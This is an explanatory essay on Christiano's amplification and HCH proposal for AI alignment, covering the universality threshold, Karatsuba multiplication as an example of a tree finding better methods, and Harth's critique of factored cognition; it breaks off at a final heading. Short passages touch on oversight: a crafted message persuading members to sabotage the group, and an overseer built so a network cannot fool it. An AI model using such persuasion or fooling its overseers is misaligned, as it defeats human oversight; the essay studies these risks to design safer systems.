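# Better ways of dividing work as the sign that a consultation system has crossed the universality threshold

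## Trees of short consultations and what it means for one to be universal

A consultation tree answers a hard question by dividing the work among many members, each of which has only a short time and sees only a small part of the problem. The members can be people or AI models. One member receives the question, puts sub-questions to others and builds an answer from their replies. Those members may put sub-questions to further members, and so on. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their users want), proposed such trees in 2016 to specify what a very capable AI system should answer when no single person could work out the answer alone. Roughly, it should answer as a huge group of careful people would if each took one small step.

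The proposal is only interesting if large trees can do much more than their members. Christiano asked whether enough limited members could together become arbitrarily capable, or whether they would get stuck at some level however many joined. The universality threshold is the level of member ability that separates these two outcomes. One suggested sign of having crossed it is that a tree can work out better methods than its members started with, and then use them. A method here is a reusable way of splitting a kind of task into sub-questions, combining the answers and checking them. A tree that can improve its methods seems to have a way to become more capable besides adding members.

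### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means building a stronger question-answerer out of many calls to a weaker one. In Christiano's recipe, a person receives a question Q, a copy of some system A to consult, and a time limit. The limit is twenty seconds in his toy example and might be eight hours in a serious version. The amplified system, A⁺, returns whatever answer the person has when the time runs out.

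The toy example asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. On its own, A replies that it doesn't know. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks A how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

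A had every fact in that answer but could not produce it. The person supplied the plan, which was to find a measure, apply it to both substances, and compare the results. The same plan works for comparing the hardness of two metals or the populations of two cities. Much of the dispute about the threshold is over where such plans come from once the easy ones have all been used.

Christiano then repeats the step. H stands for what a person does with their own tools and a fixed amount of time, and ∅ is an empty system that never answers. ∅⁺ is a person working alone, ∅⁺⁺ is a person who can consult people working alone, and each further plus sign adds a layer. Every system in the series can be expanded into a simple program built only from calls to H, although the number of calls grows very quickly. If each member asks two sub-questions, a tree with thirty layers below the top has more than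 two billion members.

Christiano argued that, under some simple regularity assumptions, the series approaches a limit very close to what he calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. Nobody can build HCH, since the recursion never ends, but it is useful as an upper limit on what any number of rounds of this kind of amplification can do.

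Andreas Stuhlmüller described a version that people can run in a talk for Ought (2018), a non-profit that studied whether complex thinking can be cut into small pieces. Each member gets a workspace with one question in it and perhaps fifteen minutes. The member can write notes, ask sub-questions or reply, and has a budget to divide among the sub-questions. Members can't see each other's workspaces, only the questions and answers that pass between them, so no one builds up a private understanding of the whole problem over weeks. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* discusses practical problems with this, such as the extra time to think that members get while they wait for replies to sub-questions. Ought's preferred fix was to let a different worker take over the workspace after each sub-question. With an unlimited budget, this scheme becomes HCH.

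Because the computation in a full tree grows exponentially with its depth, the scheme uses distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slow amplified system. In the method described in Stuhlmüller's talk for Ought, a model is first trained to answer as a small tree does, such as one member consulting two others. Copies of the model then form a second tree of the same size, in which each adviser is about as capable as the whole first tree. After n rounds, the model approximates a computation that would take on the order of 2ⁿ steps in full. This assumes that the training loses little, and Stuhlmüller expected that some subjects would be hard to distill efficiently. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the scheme with Christiano at length, also noticed that the tree may reach one skill by using another that is harder for a model to learn. These problems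 with training don't determine whether a tree is universal. A universal tree could still be impossible to distill, and a model that accurately copied a stuck tree would have the same limits.

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano made the question of getting stuck more precise. A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input, so a question-answering system is a policy. Let 𝒫 be a class of policies, and write A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they think might arise. Many pairs will not be comparable, because one system may be better at chemistry and the other at law.

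Then C is reachable from A if either

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some B in 𝒫 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

In other words, there is a chain of policies A = B₀, B₁, …, Bₖ = C in which Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every step. Bᵢ₊₁ can be a little worse than Bᵢ⁺, as a distilled model usually will be. Amplifying a better policy is not guaranteed to give a better result than amplifying a worse one, so a simpler definition that amplifies A repeatedly and checks what the results can match might not be transitive.

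An obstruction is a division of 𝒫 into two sets, Low and High, such that A⁺ ⪰ C never holds for any A in Low and any C in High. An obstruction exists exactly when some policy is not reachable from another. Suppose C is not reachable from A. Put A and everything reachable from A into Low, and the rest, including C, into High. If amplifying a policy in Low could match a policy in High, the policy in High would also be reachable from A and so would belong in Low, a contradiction. Conversely, any chain from Low to High would need a step that crosses between the sets, which an obstruction rules out. Christiano also counts a numerical score on policies as an obstruction if amplification cannot raise the score past some value.

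An obstruction is always relative to a particular amplification procedure. If researchers outside the tree give its members a better procedure, the plus sign now stands for that procedure, and the old obstruction may no longer apply. But members can already ask anything, including meta-questions, which are questions about how to approach other questions, so any method they discover this way was already within reach of the original procedure. A tree therefore cannot overcome a true obstruction by inventing a new method. If its members invent a method that gets past an apparent obstruction, this only shows that the obstruction was not real.

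In these terms, members are above the universality threshold if no important obstruction lies between them and arbitrarily capable policies. The word "important" is needed because some obstructions clearly exist that Christiano does not mind, such as facts that only one person knows and nobody has time to draw out.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Computational universality is the easiest kind to achieve. A tree has it if it can run any program that a computer can run. Ought's taxonomy contains two short arguments that ordinary trees qualify. Both rely on pointers, which are references to data that a member can pass along without opening. A tree needs pointers to sort a list of a million numbers, because the list would not fit into any member's question. Members can also use pointers to simulate an interpreter for a programming language or a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer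 that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the Turing machine simulation, each member carries out a single step and needs to see only the current place on the tape.

A patient clerk with a card of rules could do that job, so the threshold would be very low in this sense. Stuhlmüller concluded that when a tree fails at a problem, its members must have failed to come up with the right program by combining short tasks, since the tree could have run that program. The members could try every program in turn, but the tree would also have to judge which one works.

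Christiano's own sense of "universal" is about capability, and it grew out of a worry about security. A clever enough message might persuade a member to sabotage the group, and adding a hundred copies of that member wouldn't help, because the same message would persuade them all. His remedy was to let members see only questions so simple that people could search through them for dangerous ones beforehand. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible questions, which is the number of two-word combinations from a vocabulary of 10,000, and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. This leaves what he calls an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions. A table with a billion rows could hold all of this overseer's answers and replace the person.

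Universality in Christiano's sense, the only sense that matters for the threshold, is the question of whether enough copies of that table, consulting one another, could form arbitrarily smart groups or would get stuck. If they could, a finite list of responses to simple questions contains a core of reasoning, and repeating it is enough to build such groups. Ought set a similar standard for systems that people might build: for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation should be enough. Stuhlmüller treated it as an open question in 2018. The pessimistic answer has a long history in AI research, where "bootstrap fallacy" was a name for the belief that machines could improve themselves without limit. For decades, learning programs had improved for a while and then plateaued at a disappointing level.

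Ascription universality, another notion of Christiano's, compares what two systems know. Let C be any computation, such as a neural network that classifies photographs, and let A[C] be a question-answering system that oversees C with somewhat more computing power. The family A[·] is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] is at least as well informed as C under any reasonable way of reading beliefs into C. This means that an observer who heard what both believed about some quantity would adopt A[C]'s belief. Such an overseer would be hard for the network to fool. But the property only compares an overseer with something slightly smaller than itself, so it does not by itself settle how capable a tree can become when nothing limits its size.

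### What is lost when members see only small pieces

Dai gave the standard example of what the impoverished overseer loses. A bilingual person has learned to translate from a great many examples. They cannot inspect this skill and can use it only by reading a sentence and letting the translation come. If no member may read the whole sentence, no one can use the skill. Christiano accepted this, writing that translations will get worse and that after enough rounds the tree may contain no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

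Dai and Christiano tried a smaller version of the problem, in which the tree only has to find the meaning of an English sentence. Dai chose a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children in a class, some of whom couldn't sit still, because it is subtly ambiguous. It may refer to a few of the undisciplined children, or it may mean more loosely that the undisciplined ones tended to fidget. Christiano proposed cutting the sentence in two at every possible place, asking for the plausible meanings of each half, and then asking how plausible each combination is. Twenty words allow nineteen cuts, and the halves need cutting as well, so a tree that never reused an answer would ask for the meaning of some phrase 3¹⁹ times, or about 1.2 billion, although the sentence has only 210 stretches of consecutive words. Christiano could see how to get the plainer reading this way, but he was not sure that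 the tree could find the looser one without an enormous search through other texts.

Christiano accepts this because he sees the translator's skill as a store of facts about French and English that happens to sit in a brain. Nobody expected amplification to produce facts about the world without contact with the world. A universal tree needs a good way of turning information into behaviour as the information comes in. So he suggests testing instead whether a tree would still be universal if its members had never learned the skill. A person who speaks only English can reason well, and could in principle work out French from a large enough library. A tree of such people would do it by asking whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, where else in the library it appears, and which meanings fit all of those places.

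Stuhlmüller presented a similar view in the Ought talk. He argued that if trees are to do more than people can, they cannot rely on their members' native sense of language, because then they could never handle a language that no member speaks. He thought dividing the work well is substantially harder than doing the original task.

The reply is convincing for vocabulary and idiom, but less so for skills the tree needs in order to relearn anything. Dai pointed out that people also have knowledge they cannot put into words about what a request means and how to do a task, and that they may be able to apply it only when they see the whole task. If skill at dividing work is knowledge of this kind, then splitting up the work damages the ability that was meant to make up for the other losses.

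Dai also saw that the optimistic position could become hard to test. If someone names a task that the tree seems unable to do, a defender can answer that a tree capable of general science would invent whatever tools it lacked. No example can refute that answer. Christiano did not think the tree had to do science first. He expected it to rely on whatever mechanism an ordinary trained system uses to learn the task. Still, neither one failure nor one success shows which side of the threshold a tree is on, and a success may only mean that its members already knew the right method. It makes more sense to look at how a tree gets its methods.

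### The proposed sign

The proposal is that a consultation tree has crossed the universality threshold if, by consulting its own members, it works out better methods for splitting and checking tasks than those members began with, and then uses those methods.

The threshold and the two outcomes on either side of it come from Christiano. He also guessed that a core of reasoning, if someone found one, would look more like an automatic version of how people work out answers to philosophical questions than like a set of those answers. The part about methods comes from Stuhlmüller. He argued in the talk for Ought that if a tree is to reach very high capability, its members cannot keep picking good ways to divide each problem by themselves, and will have to use the tree to reason about which divisions would work.

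The discussion of checking comes mainly from Dai, who asked how a tree could discover which part of its own division of work had caused a bad answer. Dai also offered the boldest version of the idea, as a guess at what Christiano had in mind. In this version, continued amplification eventually leads the tree to work out a better form of rationality from first principles and use it to relearn everything else. Ought's taxonomy raises the opposite possibility, that a tree might be able to repair its own faults by reasoning about large computations, but might need those faults repaired before it could do such reasoning.

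The sign as a whole is an inference from these pieces, and none of the three stated it. Stuhlmüller claims that a universal tree must find better methods. The sign relies on the converse, that a tree which finds better methods is universal. The converse needs a further argument, because a tree could find one better method and never find another.

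## The case that a tree can find better ways to divide its work

In his talk for Ought (2018), Stuhlmüller discussed several kinds of thinking that a consultation tree might do: arithmetic, rough estimates, probability, causal reasoning and finally meta-reasoning, which he called in some ways the most important. A member with fifteen minutes will usually split a question in the first way that comes to mind, and Stuhlmüller didn't think such splits would let a tree compete with other systematic ways of solving problems.

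### Meta-questions and their budget

Perhaps the simplest meta-question is a request for a hint. In one scheme from Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016), one copy of a system asks a second copy for a useful hint before each action. Christiano wrote that the hint may not help much, but that it shouldn't be hard to come up with one that is better than nothing.

In Stuhlmüller's construction, a member given problem #1 asks two sub-questions. The first is "What approach should we take to problem #1?", and the reply is labeled #2. The member then asks, "What is the result of executing approach #2 to question #1?", and the reply is the answer to the problem. Other members handle both sub-questions and can ask more of their own, so thousands of people might help choose the approach before anyone starts on the problem.

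Members can divide the question of how to approach a problem as they would any other question. Alex Zhu (2018) gave the example of a hard mathematics problem in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an explanation of Christiano's plans that Christiano endorsed as reasonable. A tree could list possible approaches and then try each one, treating the result as a new problem. To make the list, members would look at features of the problem and ask whether they had solved anything similar, and different members could take different features.

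A member can also ask a question one level up, about how to look for approaches to problems of this kind. The reply guides whoever answers the question about approach. The construction doesn't limit the number of levels, but each one uses part of the budget, and whoever answers at the top has to start from their own judgement, which is where critics of the idea expect it to fail.

In the budget scheme from Ought's taxonomy, a member sets a maximum budget for each sub-question. When the reply arrives, the system deducts only what the sub-question used, so a meta-question with a quick answer leaves nearly all of the budget for the problem itself. Stuhlmüller expected that a larger budget for the meta-question could radically change the approach, and that the same would be true one level up. He gave no rule for dividing the budget among the levels. An obvious rule is to keep working on the meta-question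 as long as this is expected to save more of the budget than it uses, but the member has to guess that saving in advance.

### Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers

Multiplication shows how much a method can be worth, because the work is easy to count. Take two numbers x and y with 1,024 digits each, far too long for one member to multiply in a sitting. The member at the top can cut each number in half, so that x = a·10⁵¹² + b and y = c·10⁵¹² + d. Then

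xy = ac·10¹⁰²⁴ + (ad + bc)·10⁵¹² + bd.

Multiplying by a power of ten only adds zeros, so the member is left with some addition and four products of 512-digit numbers: ac, ad, bc and bd. The member gives each product to another member, who splits the digits of each number in half again. After ten levels the numbers have one digit each, and the tree needs 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 one-digit products.

Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to manage with three products at each level. The formula uses ad and bc only as a sum, and

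ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

The member needs ac and bd anyway, so one further product, (a + b)(c + d), replaces two. Ten levels now need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 one-digit products. There is a small complication, because a + b can have one digit more than a or b. A version with differences avoids it:

ad + bc = ac + bd − (a − b)(c − d).

For 47 × 86, the three products are 4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 6 = 42 and (4 − 7)(8 − 6) = −6. The middle term is 32 + 42 + 6 = 80, and the answer is 3,200 + 800 + 42 = 4,042.

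| | Four products per split | Three products per split |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit products | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |
| Members who split a product | 349,525 | 29,524 |
| All members | 1,398,101 | 88,573 |

These counts leave out the members who do the additions. Karatsuba's method needs more additions at each split, but it makes so many fewer splits that it needs fewer additions in total.

Suppose the member at the top can use at most 100,000 consultations, again ignoring additions. The obvious method reaches that limit long before the multiplication is finished. If the member first uses 10,000 consultations asking how to approach the problem and gets back Karatsuba's method, the remaining 90,000 are enough, because the multiplication needs 88,572. The advantage also grows with the size of the problem. Each time the numbers double in length, the obvious method needs four times as many one-digit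 products and Karatsuba's needs three times as many. With 1,048,576 one-digit products, the obvious method can multiply 1,024-digit numbers and Karatsuba's can multiply 4,096-digit numbers.

Could a tree have found the method? People took a very long time to find it. According to Scientific American, mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that the work of multiplying must grow with the square of the number of digits. Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician, conjectured this at a Moscow seminar in 1960. He thought that if a better method existed, somebody would already have found it. Karatsuba, then 23, attended the seminar. By his own account, reproduced in *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he found the method in less than a week while trying to prove the conjecture. Karatsuba and Ofman (1962) published it in a two-page paper, *Multiplication of many-digital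 numbers by automatic computers*.

An optimist can take encouragement from this, because people had multiplied for thousands of years and the answer came within days once someone worked hard on whether there was a better way. But Karatsuba was a trained mathematician who could keep the problem in his head all week, which no member of a tree can do.

The discovery does seem to break into small steps, though. A member could notice that the formula uses ad and bc only as a sum, and ask whether a single product contains both. The simplest expressions in a and b are a, b, a + b and a − b, and there are four like them in c and d. Multiplying one from each set gives 16 possible products, and there are 560 ways to choose three of them. Members could test all 560 and would find that four work. Deciding to look among products of sums is the step that takes insight, and a tree would have to reach it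 by asking about approaches.

Checking the method is much easier than finding it. Anyone who has learned school algebra can multiply out (a + b)(c + d) and subtract ac and bd to get ad + bc. People who know only arithmetic can share the checking. No letter in the identity is squared, so if the two sides agree in the 16 cases where each letter is 0 or 1, they agree for all numbers. Sixteen members could take one case each, although somebody would have to know that 16 cases are enough. Few methods outside mathematics can be checked this easily.

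The history of multiplication also has an example of going up a level, from finding one method to finding a way to produce methods. Andrei Toom and Stephen Cook later generalized Karatsuba's idea to numbers cut into any number of parts, which gave a whole series of methods. For k parts, the obvious method needs k² smaller products and theirs needs 2k − 1, so cutting each number into three takes five products instead of nine. Larger values of k save work only on longer numbers, because the additions and other small steps also increase with k.

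### Where short-lived members keep a method

A method is of little use if it is lost with the member who thought of it. The member who does the next multiplication was not there when the tree found Karatsuba's method, and may have only fifteen minutes to work.

The simplest place to keep a method is in the wording of a sub-question. A member who has received Karatsuba's method can ask others to multiply #1 by #2 by finding three particular products and combining them in a particular way. If the method is too long to write out, the sub-question can include a pointer to it instead. The label #2 in Stuhlmüller's construction is such a pointer, so the member who asked for an approach can pass it on without reading it, and whoever carries it out opens as much of it as they need.

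The tree can also reuse earlier work. In a scheme from Stuhlmüller's talk, before the system shows a member a situation, it checks whether another member has already faced the same one. If so, it repeats what that member did. Ought's taxonomy describes this as especially powerful together with pointers. A member who splits two numbers without looking at their digits would do the same with any other two numbers of that length. The 29,524 splits in Karatsuba's tree then reduce to ten cases, one for each length, and the one-digit products to a hundred. People would work through those cases and a few hundred more for addition and subtraction, and the system could do the rest by repetition. Such simple storage works only when two situations match exactly. Stuhlmüller considered it significantly harder to imitate members in situations that nobody has faced before.

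Zhu asked how people who know no calculus could work out how to build a rocket, and he compared them to ants in a colony. For knowledge that takes years to build up, he proposed a shared memory that every member can read and write, though he admitted he was still somewhat confused about the details. Ought's taxonomy describes another option, which keeps workspaces open after their first reply. When someone improves a reply, the system marks the workspaces that relied on it as stale, and other members revise them. This way, a method that the tree finds late can still improve work that looked finished.

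Methods can also be written into a manual. William Saunders, who wrote several analyses of Christiano's proposal, imagined a research team that runs many experiments on dividing work and records what it learns in a manual, which a worker called Bob studies and follows. Saunders described Bob as in effect a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table would be too large to write down. Unlike the table, Bob can still answer a question that has a typo in it. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a later primer, took a step towards writing such instructions as software, using the word "recipes" for programs that describe how to break down a task.

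A manual counts towards the proposed sign only if members of the tree produced it by consulting one another, because a manual written by researchers outside the tree changes the amplification procedure.

Distillation can preserve a method without anyone writing it down, because the members of the next tree are copies of a model that learned from the improved answers. However, the model may produce those answers by a different method, in which case the improvement would survive but people who looked for the original method might not find it.

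All of these stores depend on some member being able to understand the method, or at least the part in front of them, in the time available. Christiano raised a case where this looks doubtful. The tree has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member lasts one day and has never encountered calculus. Perhaps no sequence of lessons could teach anyone the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many members, who would still have to write correct sentences about the theory. In 2016 he called this a hard problem.

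Christiano was more confident two years later, in the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that members can divide up both a piece of knowledge and the work done with it. If a theory describes reality as the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B, one person could be responsible for A and another for B. He claimed that anything people can formalize can be divided this way, because intuition is only a faster way to reach what formal steps would also reach.

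This answer is good for calculus, which mathematicians have formalized completely, but less convincing for a researcher's sense of which idea is worth trying, since nobody has written that down. For strokes of insight, Christiano proposed a brute-force search through possible solutions, perhaps ones that people suggest, with the tree judging each candidate. The search for Karatsuba's method among 560 choices is a tiny version of this. Harder problems could have an astronomical number of candidates, which Christiano accepted because nobody has to run the full tree.

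How much each member can inherit also depends on how long they last. Christiano asked one sceptic in the same discussion whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, really couldn't match a single scientist thinking for a year. The sceptic agreed that they probably could, but was much less sure about scientists with ten minutes each. Another participant worried that even a week might be too short, because a scientist could spend all of it absorbing what earlier scientists had done and have no time left to add anything.

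### A finite core for reasoning

A few hundred stored cases are enough to multiply numbers of any length, as long as the system can reuse them any number of times. Christiano argued that some finite set of cases must also be enough for reasoning in general, if humans are universal.

A person can read and hear only so much in one lifetime, so the number of conversations they could ever have is finite. A table could therefore list what the person would say next at every point in every one of those conversations, and it would respond exactly as the person would. If enough copies of the person could form arbitrarily capable groups, enough copies of the table could too, and this finite list of questions and answers would be a sufficient core for reasoning.

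Given the assumption, this proves that a core exists, but the core could be extremely large. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ messages of 1,000 characters, and the table needs a row for every one that a person might receive. The impoverished overseer has only about 10⁹ rows. The argument doesn't show that a core that small exists, and Christiano wrote that finding a small one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. Assuming that amplification works well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand and a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans.

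The argument also assumes that humans are universal. Zhu reported that Christiano thinks chimpanzees are not universal, but most humans above some level of intelligence are. Zhu defended this with a calculation about Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes the work take 100 times as long. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

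The calculation is useful because few people have any sense of what two billion years of thought could achieve. But it assumes that no threshold separates these levels, which is the point in dispute. If there is one, no amount of extra time makes up for the difference, and the ratio at that step is not 100 or any other number. Zhu also described a universal reasoner as one that can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, but that is only computational universality, which is too easy to achieve to support his conclusion.

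### Why better methods would count as evidence

A table with a billion rows is too small to hold a separate method for every kind of task. If a core of that size is universal, most methods must come from somewhere else, and the natural source is the rows about how to approach other questions. Anyone who thinks a small core can be universal should therefore expect a tree to produce methods that nobody put into it. Stuhlmüller came to expect much the same from the practical side.

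Arguments that a tree must get stuck are often based on the assumption that its members will go on dividing the work as they do now, so better methods also undermine those arguments. Anyone who knew only the obvious method would have wrongly concluded that 100,000 consultations could not multiply two 1,024-digit numbers, and Kolmogorov made a similar mistake about multiplication in general. If a tree repeatedly gets past limits that people had worked out for it, the remaining limits become less believable. A better way of looking for methods can also make the next method easier to find, which adding members under a fixed method does not do.

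However, a method that only saves work cannot carry a tree across the universality threshold. A tree of unlimited size doesn't need Karatsuba's method, for example, because the obvious method eventually gives the same answer. A method that let the tree answer questions it could not have answered before, however much work it did, would be better evidence. A method that let members who lack calculus write the relativity textbook would qualify. In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break tasks of about this difficulty into tiny pieces, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later he was happy with the progress overall but admitted that it had been much slower than he had hoped.

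A new method is stronger evidence that a tree has crossed the threshold the less likely a stuck tree would be to find it. A stuck tree could find Karatsuba's method by testing 560 combinations, if one member thought to try them. It is harder to see how a stuck tree could keep finding methods for tasks that have little in common, and get better at finding them over time.

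## The case that finding the right sub-questions cannot be delegated

A meta-question helps only if some member can answer it. Rafael Harth argued that for hard enough problems no member could, because working out what to ask is a large part of the work and cannot be separated from the rest. He made this argument at the end of a sequence of posts on factored cognition, Ought's name for breaking learning and reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. As he explained in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, he approached the subject through mathematics and the study of good reasoning, while Ought mainly ran experiments. Writing the sequence made him more pessimistic. He came to doubt that HCH would be superintelligent (far more capable than any person) and predicted that Ought's trials with people would not show otherwise.

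### How one person divides a problem

Few people know 12 × 17 by heart. Most work out 10 × 17, which they can do in one step, then 2 × 17, and then add 170 and 34. They replace a problem that is slightly too hard with easier ones. Harth thinks people do this whenever they think about something for more than a moment. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks themselves what her hobbies are, then perhaps what she has complained about lately.

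So a tree and a single person both divide their work, and any difference in what they can achieve must have another cause. To find it, Harth compared the member at the top of HCH, who has one hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Neither has to plan everything at the start, since each new question can depend on everything learned so far. Someone who expects the hundred-year thinker to become superintelligent, but isn't sure the tree would, needs to explain what the tree lacks.

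*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) defined HCH as if it were a single process, but Harth pointed out in a comment that it is a family of processes, one for each choice of person and thinking time. His argument applies to any fixed thinking time, not just an hour.

### The alternating problem

In the same discussion, a commenter called Vaniver described how a tree might prove a mathematical conjecture. The member at the top doesn't see how to prove it, but would know how if three smaller results, A, B and C, were true. Other members try to prove those, and may ask for even smaller results. Harth worries about how the member at the top knows to ask for A, B and C.

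His answer is that good questions usually come from earlier answers. In one of his examples, a person trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes starts by assuming there are finitely many and looking for a contradiction. After a while they realize they could instead take any finite set of primes and try to construct one more, which is a much clearer problem. In another, a chess player studies several lines of play, notices that the same enemy bishop can trap her queen in most of them, and only then knows to ask what to do about the bishop.

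A person with a hundred years can go back and forth between asking and answering millions of times, while a member with an hour can do it perhaps sixty times. Harth calls this the alternating problem. The member's one advantage is that each answer arrives complete, with a whole tree's work behind it, while the person may make only a little progress on each question.

To compare the two, Harth gave every question *q* a difficulty *d(q)* and measured progress on it by a number *y*. The question is solved once *y* ≥ *d(q)*. How much does the answer to one sub-question add to *y*?

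Perhaps it adds a fixed share of the difficulty, *c·d(q)*. In that case 1/*c* answers would always be enough, and with *c* = 0.1 ten answers would solve any question at all. Harth thought this was clearly wrong, and compared three problems to show why:

- Write 1/(*a* + *bi*) in the form *c* + *di*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Someone who asks how to turn the denominator into a real number is almost finished.
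- Prove that for no linear operator *T* on seven-dimensional space is *T*² + *T* + *I* nilpotent. Learning that an operator is nilpotent if repeating it often enough turns every vector into zero is only a small step.
- Decide whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous problem that was open when Harth wrote. Learning the smallest gap that mathematicians have proved to recur between primes gets one almost nowhere.

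Harth preferred a rule in which each answer adds a fixed share of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. If *f(t)* is the progress after *t* questions, then

*f(t)* = *f(t − 1)* + *c·f(t − 1)* = (1 + *c*)·*f(t − 1)*.

Set *f*(0) = 1. Each question multiplies progress by 1 + *c*, so *f(t)* = (1 + *c*)ᵗ.

With *c* = 0.1, a member who asks 60 questions reaches a score of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 304. A long-lived thinker who gains a thousandth as much from each question, so that *c* = 0.0001, scores only 1.006 after 60 questions. The thinker catches up with the member after about 57,000 questions, or two weeks of full-time work at five seconds per question. After a million questions, the thinker's score is about 3 × 10⁴³.

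| | Questions | Gain from each | Final progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member with one hour | 60 | 10% | 304 |
| The same member with twice the gain | 60 | 20% | 56,000 |
| Member with eight hours | 480 | 10% | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Long-lived thinker | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The units are arbitrary, and Harth warned that real progress comes in jumps. The two middle rows, which are not part of his example, show how much the result depends on the numbers. A member who could ask one question a minute for about seventeen and a half hours would match the long-lived thinker.

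### The ceiling, and why meta-questions may not lift it

In the model, a member with an hour can solve any question of difficulty up to 304 if the answers to its sub-questions are right. If those sub-questions are easier, other members can solve them in the same way, and so on down the tree. A member can't solve a question of difficulty 400, because the hour runs out even if every reply is perfect. Asking another member to solve the whole question doesn't help, because that member also has only an hour.

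In Christiano's terms, this is a numerical obstruction. Extra members can make the replies more reliable, but even perfect replies were not enough. In an earlier post, Harth suggested a general way to look for such a limit, which is to assume that a member can get the answer to any question slightly easier than their own, then ask how hard the remaining work is and whether it gets harder as the questions do. If it does, it will eventually be too much for one member.

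The ceiling doesn't depend on progress being exponential, because sixty gains of limited size add up to a limited total under any rule. The exponential formula explains why a very long life is worth so much, even to someone who learns slowly.

A member who doesn't know what to ask can ask the tree for good sub-questions, but whoever receives that request also has only an hour. If good questions come from earlier answers, this second member can't list them for somebody else to answer without first working through much of the problem. Harth concluded that finding the perfect questions should be roughly as hard as solving the problem outright, so there is no reason to expect the tree to find them.

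Harth found support for this in his own work. When planning the sequence, he first asked what questions are about, and he wrote a post to answer that. Another early post was about dependency graphs. Neither topic turned out to be a useful part of the problem, but he wouldn't have known that without writing the posts. He also pointed out that people who are stuck usually want a new angle more than help with a definite sub-problem. If finding the next useful sub-question were always a task of limited difficulty, he argued, nobody would get stuck. He speculated that finding sub-questions might be most of the work.

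Harth was more hopeful about debate, a scheme in which one AI system defends an answer, another challenges one part of the defence, and a person judges only that part. A powerful system divides the problem, so the person never has to. Harth showed how this could work for the problem about *T*² + *T* + *I* by splitting the proof into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which anyone who remembers school algebra can check without knowing what an operator is. A member who had to discover the proof would first need to think of writing the expression this way. They would also need to think of using the fact that every operator on a real space with an odd number of dimensions has an eigenvalue (a number by which it stretches some vector), which is the only reason the problem's seven dimensions matter.

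One person's reflections on his own writing are weak evidence about what trees can do. The argument about meta-questions also has a gap. The member who receives a meta-question has their own tree, whose members could try many sub-questions, see which ones help and report back. The alternation between asking and answering would then be spread over many members' lives. Harth needs to explain why the understanding gained this way would not reach the member who needs it.

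### The translation problem

His reason was that members can share only what they put into words. A member who consults a tree that works for a thousand hours reads its reply but hasn't done the thousand hours of thinking. Somebody had to turn the insight into text, and the reader has to turn the text back into an insight. Harth calls this the translation problem.

It makes new skills hard to acquire. A member who lacks a skill like that of Dai's translator and can't learn it within the hour has to work without it, even if other members have it.

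Useful discoveries can also get lost on the way up. Suppose a member asks question *q*, and the member who receives it asks *q′* in order to answer *q*. The answer to *q′* might matter more to the whole problem than *q* does, but the member at the top will see only the answer to *q*. Harth believed that one of the main ideas in his sequence began as a footnote. A member of the tree who tried an idea last week has already handed in a report and left, so they can't speak up when a colleague suggests it, as they could in an ordinary meeting.

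The same problem makes meta-questions more work to ask later on. At the start, a member can just ask how to approach the problem. Half an hour in, they also have to write down everything they have worked out so far. Harth thought this was why people tend to imagine a meta-question being asked only once in a tree, at the beginning, although it would be useful throughout. Questions that need so much context also fit badly with Ought's idea of mostly independent tasks.

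Suppose a member in the toy model reaches 304 and writes notes from which the next member can recover only 1% of that understanding. The second member starts at about 3 instead of 1 and reaches about 930. After ten such handovers, the score is about 20 million. It keeps growing without limit as long as each member recovers more than 1/304, or about 0.33%, of the previous member's understanding. The limit on one member's questions therefore doesn't put a ceiling on the tree unless the translation problem is very severe.

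It could still be that severe, because this calculation leaves out the time it takes to read the notes. If notes get longer as the understanding grows, reading them may eventually take the whole hour. So the argument for a ceiling depends on whether members can take in a growing body of understanding, or the part of it they need, in a fixed time. Christiano answered that no member needs all of it, because the tree can divide knowledge as well as work.

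In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano and the commenter cousin_it put numbers on the example of general relativity. Each person has one day and can ask ten questions, and the tree has ten levels, for a total of about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could use pointers, though he said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. This objection is serious only if some member has to understand the whole theory.

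### Weak and strong HCH

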